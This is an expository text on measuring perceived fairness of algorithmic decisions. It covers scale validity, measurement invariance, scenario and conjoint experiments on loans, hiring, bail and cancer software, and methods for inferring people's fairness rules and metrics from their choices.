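Items can agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) measured perceived fairness with three statements: that AI recommendations are trustworthy, generally fair and generally unbiased. The answers were consistent (alpha = 0.87), but the first statement is about trust, and people who like AI may agree with all three without having thought about fairness. Anyone who used this scale to study whether fairness increases trust would find a correlation partly because the fairness score already includes trust.

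### Construct validity

Construct validity is how far a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought the psychological literature on it to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argue that many harms from algorithms come from a mismatch between a concept and its measurement, as when a risk score treats arrests as if they were crimes. They distinguish seven kinds of evidence for validity, which can be applied to a bank's fairness questionnaire as follows:

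| Kind of validity | What to check |
|---|---|
| Face | Applicants agree that the questions are about fairness |
| Content | The items cover the whole definition, including respect and explanation |
| Convergent | Scores agree with those from another fairness measure |
| Discriminant | Scores can be told apart from trust, or from pleasure at getting a loan |
| Predictive | Scores predict related behaviour, such as formal complaints |
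| Hypothesis | Scores support plausible theories, for example by rising after the bank corrects errors in its files |
| Consequential | Using the scores does not do harm, for example by rewarding soothing letters over better decisions |

Discriminant validity, the degree to which scales measure different things, is especially important here because ratings of fairness, trust and satisfaction tend to be correlated. Suppose a fairness scale and a trust scale correlate at 0.80, and each has a reliability of 0.85. Dividing the correlation by √(0.85 × 0.85) corrects for measurement error and gives 0.94. Respondents in that study barely distinguish fairness from trust, so reporting separate findings for each would be misleading.

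Content validity is the hardest to establish because people disagree about what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested construct and ask researchers to state which understanding they are measuring. A scale with only equity items can be a valid measure of perceived equity, but it becomes invalid when researchers call the score "fairness" and draw conclusions about people who care more about need.

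### Comparing groups and languages

A scale that works within one group may still give misleading comparisons between groups. Measurement invariance is the condition that people with the same perceived fairness give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. For each item, factor analysis assumes that:

answer = intercept + loading × perceived fairness + error

If the loadings are equal across groups, researchers can compare how perceived fairness relates to other measures, such as trust, in each group. To compare average scores, they also need equal intercepts. Researchers usually test for equality by fitting the model with the loadings or intercepts free to differ between groups, then fitting it again with them held equal and checking whether the fit is clearly worse.

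Colquitt's item on whether people have been able to appeal the outcome could fail this test at a bank. Suppose approved and refused applicants think equally well of the procedure and give 4 out of 5 on the other six procedural items. Refused applicants have appealed and also answer 4 on this item. Approved applicants never had a reason to appeal, so they answer 1. Their average is about 3.6, against 4.0 for the refused, and the bank would wrongly conclude that refused applicants find its procedure fairer. Asking whether people could have appealed if they had wanted to would reduce the problem.

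Translation can have a similar effect. A German questionnaire can keep the English word "fair", which suggests playing by the rules, or use "gerecht", which is closer to "just". A lottery for school places may seem fair but hardly "gerecht", so the translator's choice could shift the average rating. Rasel and colleagues would need to rule out such shifts in their bilingual survey before comparing answers across languages. Translating an item back into the original language helps catch mistakes, but only respondents' answers can show whether the item works the same way in both languages.

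### Recent scales and the machine learning proposal

In 2021, Starke and colleagues found no validated scale for the several dimensions of perceived fairness in algorithmic decisions. Researchers have since built more measures, often for a single use. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* tested its instrument with exploratory and then confirmatory factor analysis in seven countries. The researchers acknowledge existing scales for algorithmic fairness and AI bias, but wanted items on assumptions about culture, gender and sexual orientation that matter in emotional support. A bank would have to repeat the validation before using those items to evaluate its loan decisions.

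In *Perceived Fairness and the Machine Learning Development Process*, Mishra and Khazanchi (2025) propose a scale for the way developers build a system. They held focus groups with nine machine learning developers, reviewed the literature on fairness, and drew on theories of procedural and distributive justice. They derived three attributes of perceived fairness from this work (transparency, accountability and representativeness) and divided them into 11 sub-attributes.

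The proposal is useful as a list of topics, especially because most fairness scales don't cover development, but it is unfinished as a measuring instrument. The abstract mentions empirical validation from the perspectives of practitioners and users, but the paper contains no items or test data and leaves the instrument to future work. So there is no evidence yet on whether the three attributes form separate factors, how reliable the answers would be, or how the scores would relate to other measures of fairness. A first version with three items for each sub-attribute would have 33 questions, 13 more than Colquitt's.

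The choice of attributes also needs testing. Transparency may be a cause of perceived fairness rather than part of it. Starke and colleagues describe one experiment in which transparency made an algorithm seem fairer and another in which it had no significant effect. A scale that counts transparency as part of fairness can't help settle that disagreement, because a more transparent system would score higher by definition.

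No users took part in the focus groups, and some of the attributes may mean little to them. For example, a loan applicant can only guess whether the training data represents the population, which a developer can check. If Mishra and Khazanchi want to use the finished scale to compare developers with users, they will need to interview users before writing the items, then test whether the scale measures the same thing in both groups (measurement invariance).

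## Running scenario experiments and knowing their limits

In a scenario experiment, a bank could describe the same loan software to all participants, tell only half of them that it allows appeals, and ask everyone how fair it is. If the bank assigns the two versions at random, the groups will be alike on average, so a clear gap between their ratings is an effect of the appeal. The bank's own records can't isolate that effect as well, because customers who were offered an appeal may also have used a more helpful branch.

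### Choosing what to vary

An attribute is a feature that varies between scenarios, and its levels are the values it can take. Researchers need to vary attributes separately. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes an experiment with news stories about an immigrant, in which the immigrant's face, name and country of origin all changed together. Readers may also have drawn conclusions about his education or religion, so nobody can tell which of these affected their attitudes. A bank would have the same problem if it compared "a friendly branch that explains its decisions" with "an automated lender".

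Leaving an attribute out can also mislead. A participant who reads that a loan officer makes the final decision may assume that it takes a week, and rate the system lower for being slow. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, call this masking. Stating the waiting time in every description would prevent it, but each added attribute gives participants more to read and makes them more likely to skim. Bansak and colleagues used ten attributes in a study of presidential candidates, and think online participants can handle more.

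A full factorial design uses every combination of levels. Two attributes with four and three levels make 12 versions, so 600 participants provide 50 readers for each. The number of versions grows quickly as attributes are added. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied six attributes, which made 96 versions for 579 people, or about six readers per version. The candidate study had 233,280 possible profiles and showed participants 15,090. Samples this small are not enough to compare two particular versions, but they can be pooled to compare all the versions that have an appeal with all those that don't.

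Researchers should drop combinations that make no sense, such as software that decides alone and a loan officer who explains her decision. Hainmueller and colleagues showed participants no immigrant doctors with less than two years of college. After such exclusions, some attributes occur together more often than others, and the analysis has to allow for that. Researchers should keep combinations that are merely unusual. If accurate software nearly always comes with a chance to appeal in real life, only the unusual combinations can show whether people care about the accuracy or the appeal.

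### One case or several

Showing each person several versions saves a lot of recruitment. Suppose fairness ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points at the usual 5% significance level. With separate groups, the number needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.4² ≈ 221

That makes 442 people in total. If everyone rates both versions and the two ratings correlate at 0.5, 111 people are enough.

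However, people who see both versions can work out what the study is about. They may also judge a missing appeal harshly only because the previous bank offered one. Real applicants usually deal with one bank at a time, so showing each participant a single case is better for predicting how applicants will react. Showing several cases is more useful when the aim is to choose between candidate rules. Some treatments also work only once per person, because a researcher can't convincingly tell someone that she has failed a test and then that she has passed it.

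How quickly participants tire depends on the task. Bansak and colleagues found that members of online panels could make up to 30 choices between profiles without a detectable loss of quality, but this may not hold for harder material. In Tong and colleagues' study of cancer software, which asked for three ratings in each of 28 questions, 186 of the 380 participants quit before the end.

### Random order and checks on attention

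People tend to favour the option they see first. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on AI regulation, participants chose the first of two proposals 55.8% of the time. This did not distort the estimated effects, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. Researchers should also shuffle the order of the cases and, in a table, the order of the attributes. Bansak and colleagues advise shuffling the attributes once for each participant and keeping that order, since a table whose order changes on every screen is tiring to read.

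Several kinds of check help establish whether participants took in the material:

- A comprehension quiz before the ratings. Wang, Harper and Zhu let participants reread the description, but not continue until they had answered every question correctly.
- A manipulation check, which asks people what varied or what they were told.
- An attention check, such as an instruction to select "Disagree".
- Interviews after a pilot. Tong and colleagues talked to eight students about how they had understood the questions, and then added a sentence saying that the make-up of the population was unknown.

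A strict quiz makes it more likely that an attribute has an effect, but it also makes people study a description more closely than most applicants would. Excluding people who fail a check placed after the scenario can also make the groups less comparable. If a confusing version makes more people fail, those left in that group will be unusually careful readers. It is safer to analyse everyone first and then see whether the exclusions change the result.

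### Conjoint experiments

In a conjoint experiment, each option is a table of attributes with randomly chosen levels, and participants usually pick one of two options. For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) recruited 1,919 American job seekers and showed each of them eight pairs of hiring systems. The systems varied in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent bias audit. Participants chose the system they would rather have evaluate them and rated how acceptable each one was.

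The average marginal component effect is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute moves from a reference level to another. Hainmueller and colleagues introduced it, and it is still among the most common quantities that conjoint studies estimate, according to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026).

Suppose a bank shows participants 200 pairs of loan systems, which makes 400 descriptions. Half of the descriptions include an appeal, and in half a human makes the decision. These are the numbers that participants chose:

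| Who decides | With appeal | Without appeal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.30 |
| Software | 36 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 0.02 |
| All descriptions | 116 of 200 | 84 of 200 | 0.16 |

The effect of an appeal is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. It is also the average of the two differences above it, weighted by how often each kind of system appeared. In general:

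effect = Σ p(b) × [share chosen(appeal, b) − share chosen(no appeal, b)]

Here b is a combination of the other attributes, and p(b) is how often the design produces it. The bank could estimate the effects of all its attributes at once with a linear regression, using standard errors that account for each person giving several answers.

The average effect depends on the weights. If a human made the decision in 80% of the descriptions and the two differences stayed the same, the effect would be 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.244. The bank couldn't tell from either figure that an appeal adds almost nothing when software decides alone, so it should also look at the rows separately.

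The job seekers' choices produced these effects:

| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| Appeal to a human | +0.156 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | +0.129 |
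| Explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

Because the attributes varied independently, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt could also test why people want an appeal. If its only use is to correct mistakes, it should be worth more in a system that makes more of them, but its value changed little between 10% and 30% wrongful rejections. The whole confidence interval for the change lay within five percentage points of zero, a limit the researchers had set in advance. This fits the idea that people value an appeal partly for its own sake. But participants may also have doubted that appeals work in a bad system, or taken the offer of one as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate suggested.

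The effects in such a table depend on the ranges tested. Better accuracy looks as valuable as a human decision-maker because the researchers tested a 20-point fall in wrongful rejections. If the effect is roughly proportional, a two-point fall would have been worth about 0.03. An average effect also reflects how strongly people feel, so the average effect of offering an appeal can be positive even if 40% of people would insist on one and 60% would slightly prefer to do without it.

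A forced choice also can't show whether people consider either system fair, which is why the acceptability ratings are useful. It also helps to ask people directly what matters to them. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) had participants rank attributes as well as choose between options, so that the importance they stated could be compared with the importance their choices implied. Adaptive designs, which pick each question based on earlier answers, are better suited to identifying one person's rule.

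### When the decision concerns the participant

Most scenarios describe decisions about other people, such as whether someone gets a loan or goes to jail. In early 2019, Wang, Harper and Zhu gave participants a personal stake in the decision. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and told them that the site was testing an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives workers access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. Participants read how the algorithm worked, said whether they expected to pass, and entered their worker ID so that the algorithm could supposedly evaluate their record. They were then told that they had passed or failed. The result was actually random, and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

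The description varied in five other ways. One was a table of error rates, which were about 6% for all groups in the unbiased version. In the biased version, the rates were 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and 0.7% for White workers and up to 14.1% for other racial groups. The other four were whether the organisation published details of the algorithm, who built it, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, and whether staff reviewed its decisions.

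Participants rated fairness with six statements on a seven-point scale. The analysis covered 579 people and excluded 11 others who had failed an attention check.

| Difference | Effect on perceived fairness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed instead of passed | −1.03 | −1.25 to −0.82 |
| Biased instead of similar error rates | −0.40 | −0.62 to −0.18 |

A randomly assigned "fail" lowered ratings about two and a half times as much as evidence of large differences between groups did. This is the field's best-known demonstration that outcome favourability influences ratings. It is convincing because random assignment meant that those who failed hadn't done worse work or been judged by a worse algorithm. Even people who had expected to fail gave lower ratings when they did.

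The ratio of the two effects is less certain than the effects themselves. The researchers tested only one set of biased error rates, and a wider gap might have had a larger effect. The table also didn't show whether the errors helped or harmed the people affected. A woman who read that the algorithm was wrong about 10.7% of women couldn't tell whether it had failed good workers or passed bad ones.

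None of the four development attributes had a significant effect on its own, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. But they did change how people reacted to bias. In the statistical model that included these interactions, unequal error rates lowered the algorithm's rating by about one point more when an outside company had built it than when an internal team had. They also lowered it by about half a point more when the organisation published details, perhaps because openness raised people's expectations. This second result was barely significant and was one of ten interactions in the model, so it needs replication.

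Staff review made no clear difference here, whereas the job seekers in 2026 rated a human decision-maker among the features they valued most. The study designs may explain much of the contrast. The job seekers saw two systems side by side and could immediately see that only one had a human in charge. The Mechanical Turk workers read a single description, in which staff review was one sentence among several, and then received a personal verdict. The questions also differed, since preferring a system isn't the same as rating its fairness. A bank testing whether human review matters could therefore get either result, depending on the study design and the question it asks.

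### When unequal accuracy seems fairer

Tong and colleagues studied a judgment that developers have to make: whether software should be equally accurate for two groups when it is easier to make accurate for one of them. Each of their 28 questions combined one of seven accuracy patterns with one of four data patterns. The accuracy patterns gave the results of models trained on only one race, in percent for race A and race B:

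- no figures
- equal accuracy: 90 and 90, or 70 and 70
- higher accuracy for race A: 95 and 85, or 75 and 65
- higher accuracy for race B: 85 and 95, or 65 and 75

Participants read that the two races had equal amounts of training data, that race A had three times as much, or that race A had 20 times as much, or they read nothing about the training data.

In one sample question, the separate models detect cancer with 88% accuracy for race A and 78% for race B, and there is three times as much data for race A. Participants rated three candidates for a joint model from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second 83% for both, and the third 88% for race A and 78% for race B. Everyone answered all the questions in random order and couldn't go back.

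Participants favoured equal accuracy across races when the separate models were equally accurate. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, they preferred the candidate with unequal accuracy, regardless of which race had the higher figure. This preference was clearest when the alternative was equal accuracy at the midpoint. Without any accuracy figures, participants preferred equal accuracy at the higher level.

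The training data help explain why. The preference for the unequal candidate was clearest when race A had lower accuracy despite having at least as much data as race B. A shortage of data couldn't explain such a gap, so participants may have concluded that cancer was harder to detect in race A. When race A had both more data and higher accuracy, the gap could have come from uneven data collection, and the ratings of the three candidates no longer differed significantly. The paper's abstract reverses this finding, describing the preference as strongest when the gap matched the imbalance in the data.

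Participants may have used the separate models as a reference point. They may also have doubted that a joint model could reach 88% for both races, and given the highest rating to the candidate that seemed most realistic. Asking participants whether they thought each candidate was achievable would help separate the two explanations.

The sample limits what the study can show. The researchers recruited through a computer science department's mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups on data science, and the 85 people they kept were between 21 and 42 years old. This convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to reach, resembles the people who build such software more than the patients who depend on it. The paper appeared in 2026, but participants answered between 30 November 2023 and 10 January 2024. The researchers also used a statistical test for separate groups, even though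 the same people rated all three candidates. A model that allows for repeated answers from the same person would suit the data better.

### Fair, affirmative and discriminatory algorithms

Lima and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge an algorithm that deliberately favours a group. They recruited US residents through Prolific for two experiments, one on hiring with 598 participants and one on bail with 595. Each participant read one scenario, in which an algorithm treated similar candidates alike, favoured members of historically marginalised groups, or favoured members of historically privileged ones. A control group's scenario left out how the algorithm treated groups. The texts avoided the words "affirmative" and "discriminatory", which might have prompted a reaction on their own.

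The table gives the difference from the control group in average perceived fairness, on a scale from 0 to 6:

| The algorithm | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Treats similar people alike | +0.67 | +1.14 |
| Favours marginalised groups | −0.55 | −0.85 |
| Favours privileged groups | −1.44 | −1.09 |

In hiring, participants judged it clearly fairer to favour the marginalised than the privileged. In bail decisions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This may be because job candidates compete for the same position, while releasing one defendant doesn't keep another in jail.

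In hiring, the pattern varied with participants' politics, which they reported on a five-point scale from conservative to liberal. With each step towards the liberal end, the difference in perceived fairness between the affirmative and the discriminatory algorithm grew by about 0.42 points, or 1.7 points over the whole scale. This was partly because liberals judged the discriminatory algorithm more harshly. They also trusted and supported the affirmative one more than conservatives did.

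In the bail experiment, the political differences were in the same direction but were not statistically significant, so politics may still matter there. Ratings differed by race instead, with participants who were not White rating the affirmative algorithm 0.79 points fairer than White participants did. These differences were small compared with how much participants agreed. The type of algorithm accounted for about a fifth of the variation in fairness ratings, while its interaction with politics or race accounted for about 2%.

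The experiments also tested whether a reminder of injustice would make people more favourable to the algorithms. Some participants first read that employers or courts had long treated marginalised groups worse, some only answered questions about how fair such decisions are, and some did neither. Ratings of the algorithms did not differ between these groups. In the bail experiment, people who read the text judged bail decisions in general to be less fair, so they had not ignored it. The hiring result is weaker evidence, because the researchers recruited the people who read about injustice a week after the others instead of assigning everyone at random at the same time.

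The scenarios never named the favoured groups. When Lima and colleagues asked which groups people considered marginalised, 81.6% mentioned racial minorities, 23.1% women or men, 15.6% people on low incomes and 12.8% LGBTQ+ people. Liberals were more likely to mention most of these groups. Two participants who read the same sentence may therefore have imagined and rated quite different algorithms. Leaving the groups unnamed let the researchers see whom people thought of, but a bank testing an actual policy should name the group.

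### What scenarios leave out

In most scenarios, the decision has no effect on the participants. A person who rates a fictional bank doesn't lose a house if the loan is refused, and a job seeker who asks for an appeal in a survey doesn't wait three months for the result. Wang, Harper and Zhu showed how much a personal result can shift ratings, even when only access to better-paid tasks was at stake. A refused mortgage could have a larger effect, which a scenario about a stranger can't measure.

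Scenarios also give participants facts that decision subjects never see. No applicant receives a table of error rates by race with her refusal, and no patient learns how accurate a model would have been if engineers had trained it on one race alone. Tong and colleagues chose their information to resemble what a developer knows before release. Their results are therefore relevant to how informed people might judge a design, but provide little evidence of how patients would feel about using it. A bank that wants to predict applicants' reactions should describe only what its letters and website tell them.

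The researcher also chooses which attributes the scenarios include. If the main problem at a bank is that its form can't record seasonal income, an experiment on appeals, explanations and error rates will not reveal it, however many people take part. The effects will still look precise, which may give the impression that the study covered everything important. Rasel and colleagues repeat a related warning from earlier research, that hypothetical scenarios alone can miss the social and technical setting of a real system. Interviews with applicants before the experiment can identify the missing attributes.

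Scenario experiments are useful because researchers can control what varies, which makes it possible to identify causes. In a bank's records, refused applicants differ from approved ones in income, history and the letters they received, and any of these could explain why they find the bank less fair. Random assignment breaks the links between the decision and these other factors. Hainmueller and colleagues add that their method requires no theory of how people decide, so it works whether participants weigh every attribute or look at only one.

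There is some evidence that the answers carry over to real behaviour. Bansak and colleagues cite a comparison in which conjoint experiments came close to the results of actual Swiss votes on citizenship applications. Descriptions in running text did less well than tables, showing effects in the same direction but consistently smaller. The comparison is encouraging for studies of what the public would accept, since the Swiss voters were also judging other people, but less so for studies that ask people to imagine being refused themselves.

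A bank can sometimes run a controlled experiment with real stakes. It shouldn't refuse loans at random, but it could send each rejected applicant one of two honest refusal letters, chosen at random, or introduce an appeal process in half of its branches first, and then ask applicants how fairly it treated them.

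## Inferring people's fairness rules from their choices

People can often recognise an unfair decision without being able to define fairness. Someone may be sure that a bank wronged her neighbour but have no opinion on whether approval rates or error rates should be equal across groups. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out a person's view of fairness, either by asking directly or by inferring it from their choices. To infer it, researchers show people specific cases, record their choices, and look for the rule that best explains them.

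Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, give two reasons for inferring fairness rules from people's choices. A vote between existing metrics would restrict people to definitions researchers have already written down, and people should be able to contribute without knowing how a learning algorithm works. Some evidence also suggests that direct questions are too hard. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people which was worse, software that misses cancers or software that raises false alarms. All ten answered clearly, but none could say with full confidence how much worse it was.

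### Adaptive choices between models

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a participant judges lending software by demographic parity or by equal opportunity. It shows her ten applicants, five from group A and five from group B. Four applicants in group A and two in group B would repay a loan. She sees the decisions of two models, which make two mistakes each, and says which is more discriminatory.

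| | Approvals, A and B | Repayers approved, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 of 4 and 2 of 2 |
| Model 2 | 5 and 3 | 4 of 4 and 2 of 2 |

Someone who follows demographic parity will pick Model 2 because it approves more people in group A. Someone who follows equal opportunity will pick Model 1, which rejects an applicant in group A who would repay but no such applicant in group B.

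One answer isn't enough, because people make mistakes. Assume that the two rules start out equally likely and that a participant answers against her own rule 10% of the time. If k of her answers fit demographic parity and m fit equal opportunity, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(demographic parity) = 0.9^k × 0.1^m / (0.9^k × 0.1^m + 0.1^k × 0.9^m)

After one answer that fits demographic parity, its probability is 0.9. After another, it is about 0.99. If her next answer fits equal opportunity, the probability falls back to 0.9:

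0.9² × 0.1 / (0.9² × 0.1 + 0.1² × 0.9) = 0.081 / 0.090 = 0.9

An adaptive program uses these probabilities to pick the next pair of models. A pair is useless if the same model is less fair under both rules, because the answer won't change the probabilities. With more than two rules, the program can calculate how concentrated the probabilities would be, on average, after each possible question. One measure of concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.25 for four equally likely rules. With the same 10% error, a question that splits the rules two against two raises the expected sum to 0.41, while one that separates a single rule from the other three raises it to 0.39. The program would therefore ask the evenly split question first.

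### The 2019 experiments on crime and cancer

*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) used this kind of procedure with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One hundred people judged software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and another hundred judged software that predicts skin cancer. Each person took at most 20 tests. Each test showed ten fictional people, with their race, their gender and what actually happened to them, and two algorithms' predictions about them. Participants chose the more discriminatory algorithm and explained why.

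In simulations, the adaptive program needed about 20 of the 9,262 possible tests to identify a participant's rule, while a program that picked tests at random needed at least 600. The researchers assumed that people answer more reliably when the two algorithms differ more in how unequally they treat the groups.

They wrongly predicted both that most people would want equal false positive or false negative rates in criminal justice and that most would want equal accuracy in medicine. The table gives the share of participants whom the program matched to each rule with a probability above 80%.

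| Rule | Crime | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong) | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No confident match | 14% | 24% |

The result hardly varied with gender, education or politics. When the researchers replaced demographic parity with other metrics, the program could no longer confidently match most participants to any rule, so the result wasn't simply a product of the method.

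There are still reasons to doubt that most people believe in demographic parity. It is the easiest of the four rules to apply, because people only have to count predictions and can ignore what happened afterwards. One participant matched to this rule explained a choice by saying that the algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", which could reflect a principle or a shortcut. The word "discriminatory" may also have encouraged people to compare groups rather than look for individual mistakes.

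The two algorithms in each test were also equally accurate overall, so the tests could not show whether people would give up accuracy for equality. Srivastava and colleagues examined that in a separate survey with three algorithms. The most accurate was right for 89% of women and 99% of men. The most equal was right for 86% of both, so choosing it meant accepting worse predictions for women as well as men. Participants put more weight on accuracy when the software predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu.

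Later studies make it less likely that one metric fits people in general. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics Across Borders from Human Perceptions* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024) compared four metrics in three scenarios and found that participants' preferences depended strongly on their country. In the cancer study by Tong and colleagues, participants favoured equal accuracy only when they saw no difference between the groups to begin with. The 2019 result is best read as a finding about American crowd workers who compared equally accurate algorithms.

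### Pairwise judgments about individuals

Jung and colleagues do not start from a list of metrics. They ask people to compare individuals and then train a model that respects the answers:

1. A participant sees the records of two people, say Amira and Ben. She can say that the model must treat them alike, that Amira must do at least as well as Ben, that Ben must do at least as well as Amira, or that neither has a claim relative to the other.
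2. A program turns each answer into a constraint on the two people's chances of a favourable decision. "Treat them alike" becomes a constraint in both directions.
3. The program looks for the model with the fewest errors among those that keep violations of the constraints within a set limit.

If p(x) is the probability that the model gives person x a favourable decision, the learning problem is:

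- minimise the model's error rate
- subject to p(x) − p(x′) ≤ γ + α(x, x′) for each pair in which x′ should do at least as well as x
- and to the weighted average of α being at most η

γ is the gap that the researcher tolerates for any pair, α is the excess over that gap, and η caps the average excess. Each pair is weighted by the share of participants who asked for the constraint. Suppose half of them say that Amira should do at least as well as Ben, but the model approves Ben with probability 0.8 and Amira with 0.5. If γ is 0.1, the excess is 0.2, which is multiplied by the weight of 0.5 and adds 0.1 to the total that the program averages over all pairs.

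Participants judge only how two people should fare relative to each other, not whether either deserves a loan. Jung and colleagues justify this by distinguishing fairness from justice. They cite a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, that the police had treated him unjustly by hitting him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone else too. A model that refused every applicant would satisfy every pairwise constraint, but minimising errors stops the program from choosing it.

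In one study, 43 undergraduates were each shown 50 random pairs of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked only whether the software should treat the two alike. They saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, but not whether the person was arrested again within two years. The students asked for equal treatment 1,432 times, an average of about 33 of the 50 pairs each.

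Some students' constraints reduced accuracy much more than others'. A model without constraints was wrong about 32% of defendants, while the strictest students' constraints raised this to as much as 50%, no better than a coin toss. Students who asked for more constraints generally got less accurate models (the correlation was 0.69), but the choice of pairs also mattered, since error rates differed by almost eight percentage points among students with around 16 constraints each. When the researchers pooled all the constraints, about a quarter of them accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. A development team could show participants how much accuracy those pairs lose and ask whether they still want equal treatment.

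The students were not defendants, and Jung and colleagues warn against basing policy on their answers. The researchers also evaluated the models on the training data, so the results show that a program can enforce a person's 50 judgments, but not that it would match her judgment of a new pair.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, identify a more basic limit of asking people about single cases, such as which of two people should get a kidney. Someone who wants a bank to approve equal shares of two groups can't express that by choosing between two applicants, because her answer depends on who gets the other loans. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind can't be inferred from any number of case-by-case choices, even by a researcher who suspects they exist. The limit matters less when participants compare whole models, since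 each comparison shows many decisions at once. The algorithm of Jung and colleagues can combine pairwise constraints with a conventional fairness metric, but somebody has to choose that metric by other means.

Flanigan and Si also object to forcing participants to choose. A person may be torn between two strong priorities or may not care at all, and in either case a forced choice can be arbitrary. In their simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed. The pairwise method's "no constraint" option helps a little, but it doesn't show whether a participant was torn or indifferent.

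### Metric elicitation

A developer often needs a number rather than a rule, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer. *Metric elicitation* searches for that number by asking people to compare the results of different classifiers. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced the method, and Ali and colleagues were the first to build a working version and test it on people.

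They assumed that a participant scores a classifier by weighing two kinds of correct decision:

score = a × (share of patients correctly cleared) + (1 − a) × (share of patients correctly flagged)

Each value of a corresponds to a threshold for raising the alarm. If a patient has cancer with probability p, flagging her adds (1 − a)p to the expected score, and clearing her adds a(1 − p). Flagging is the better choice when p is at least a. To find a participant's trade-off, the program therefore only has to find the threshold whose results she likes best:

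1. It takes five evenly spaced thresholds, initially 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. It shows the results of neighbouring thresholds side by side, which makes four comparisons. Each result states how many patients out of 100 the classifier would correctly flag, miss, wrongly flag and correctly clear.
3. It keeps the half of the range that contains the preferred threshold, and repeats the process there.
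4. It stops when the range is narrower than 0.05, which takes five rounds or 20 comparisons, and reports the midpoint.

The ten participants' values of a ranged from 0.031 to 0.359. The participant at 0.359 treated a missed cancer as about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm (0.641/0.359), and the two at 0.031 treated it as about 31 times as bad. The most common value besides 0.125 was 0.141, a ratio of about six. Participants found the comparisons easier than naming a ratio, but they wanted to know more about the financial and emotional consequences of each error.

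That study involved no groups, so it measured views about errors rather than about fairness between people. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) extends the theory to groups. It uses comparisons to recover the weights of different errors, the way a person measures gaps between groups, and the trade-off between the two. In a simple version, a participant wants to minimise:

(1 − λ) × error rate + λ × gap between groups

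Suppose she can't decide between a model with 10% errors and a gap of 8 points, and one with 12% errors and a gap of 2 points. Setting the two scores equal gives λ = 0.25, so to her, one point of error is as bad as three points of gap. A bank could use that ratio to choose between candidate models, provided it holds for large gaps as well as small ones.

### Ratings of selections and rankings

Researchers can also compare metrics with people's ratings. *The FairCeptron* (Ahnert, Smirnov and colleagues, 2021) presents open-source software for this. The software generates possible selections or rankings of applicants, groups these outcomes by their scores on several metrics, and shows each participant a random case from every group, so that everyone sees a wide range. Participants rate each case on a slider from "very unfair" to "very fair", and the software records how long they take and how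 much they move the slider before settling. In a demonstration, 136 volunteers rated university admissions. Their ratings of rankings mainly reflected whether better-qualified applicants came first. When a ranking departed from that order, they objected less if it favoured women than if it favoured men. Ahnert and colleagues present these findings only as an illustration, because the volunteers were not a representative sample.

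Merit was just as prominent in *Balancing Act* (Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues, 2024), which asked 480 people to rate how a school district ranked eight students for scholarships. The study compared two metrics of fair ranking. NDKL measures how close each group is to its proportional share of the top place, the top two places, the top three and so on, with more weight on the highest places. ARP pairs each student with every student from the other group and measures how often each group comes out ahead. Participants clearly favoured ranking by grades, even if that put all four students from one group above all four from the other, which is the worst possible result on both metrics.

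Participants generally preferred rankings that did well on NDKL to those that did well on ARP, but this may again have been a preference for grade order. In one pair of rankings, the one that did well on NDKL had three pairs of students out of grade order, and the one that did well on ARP had seven.

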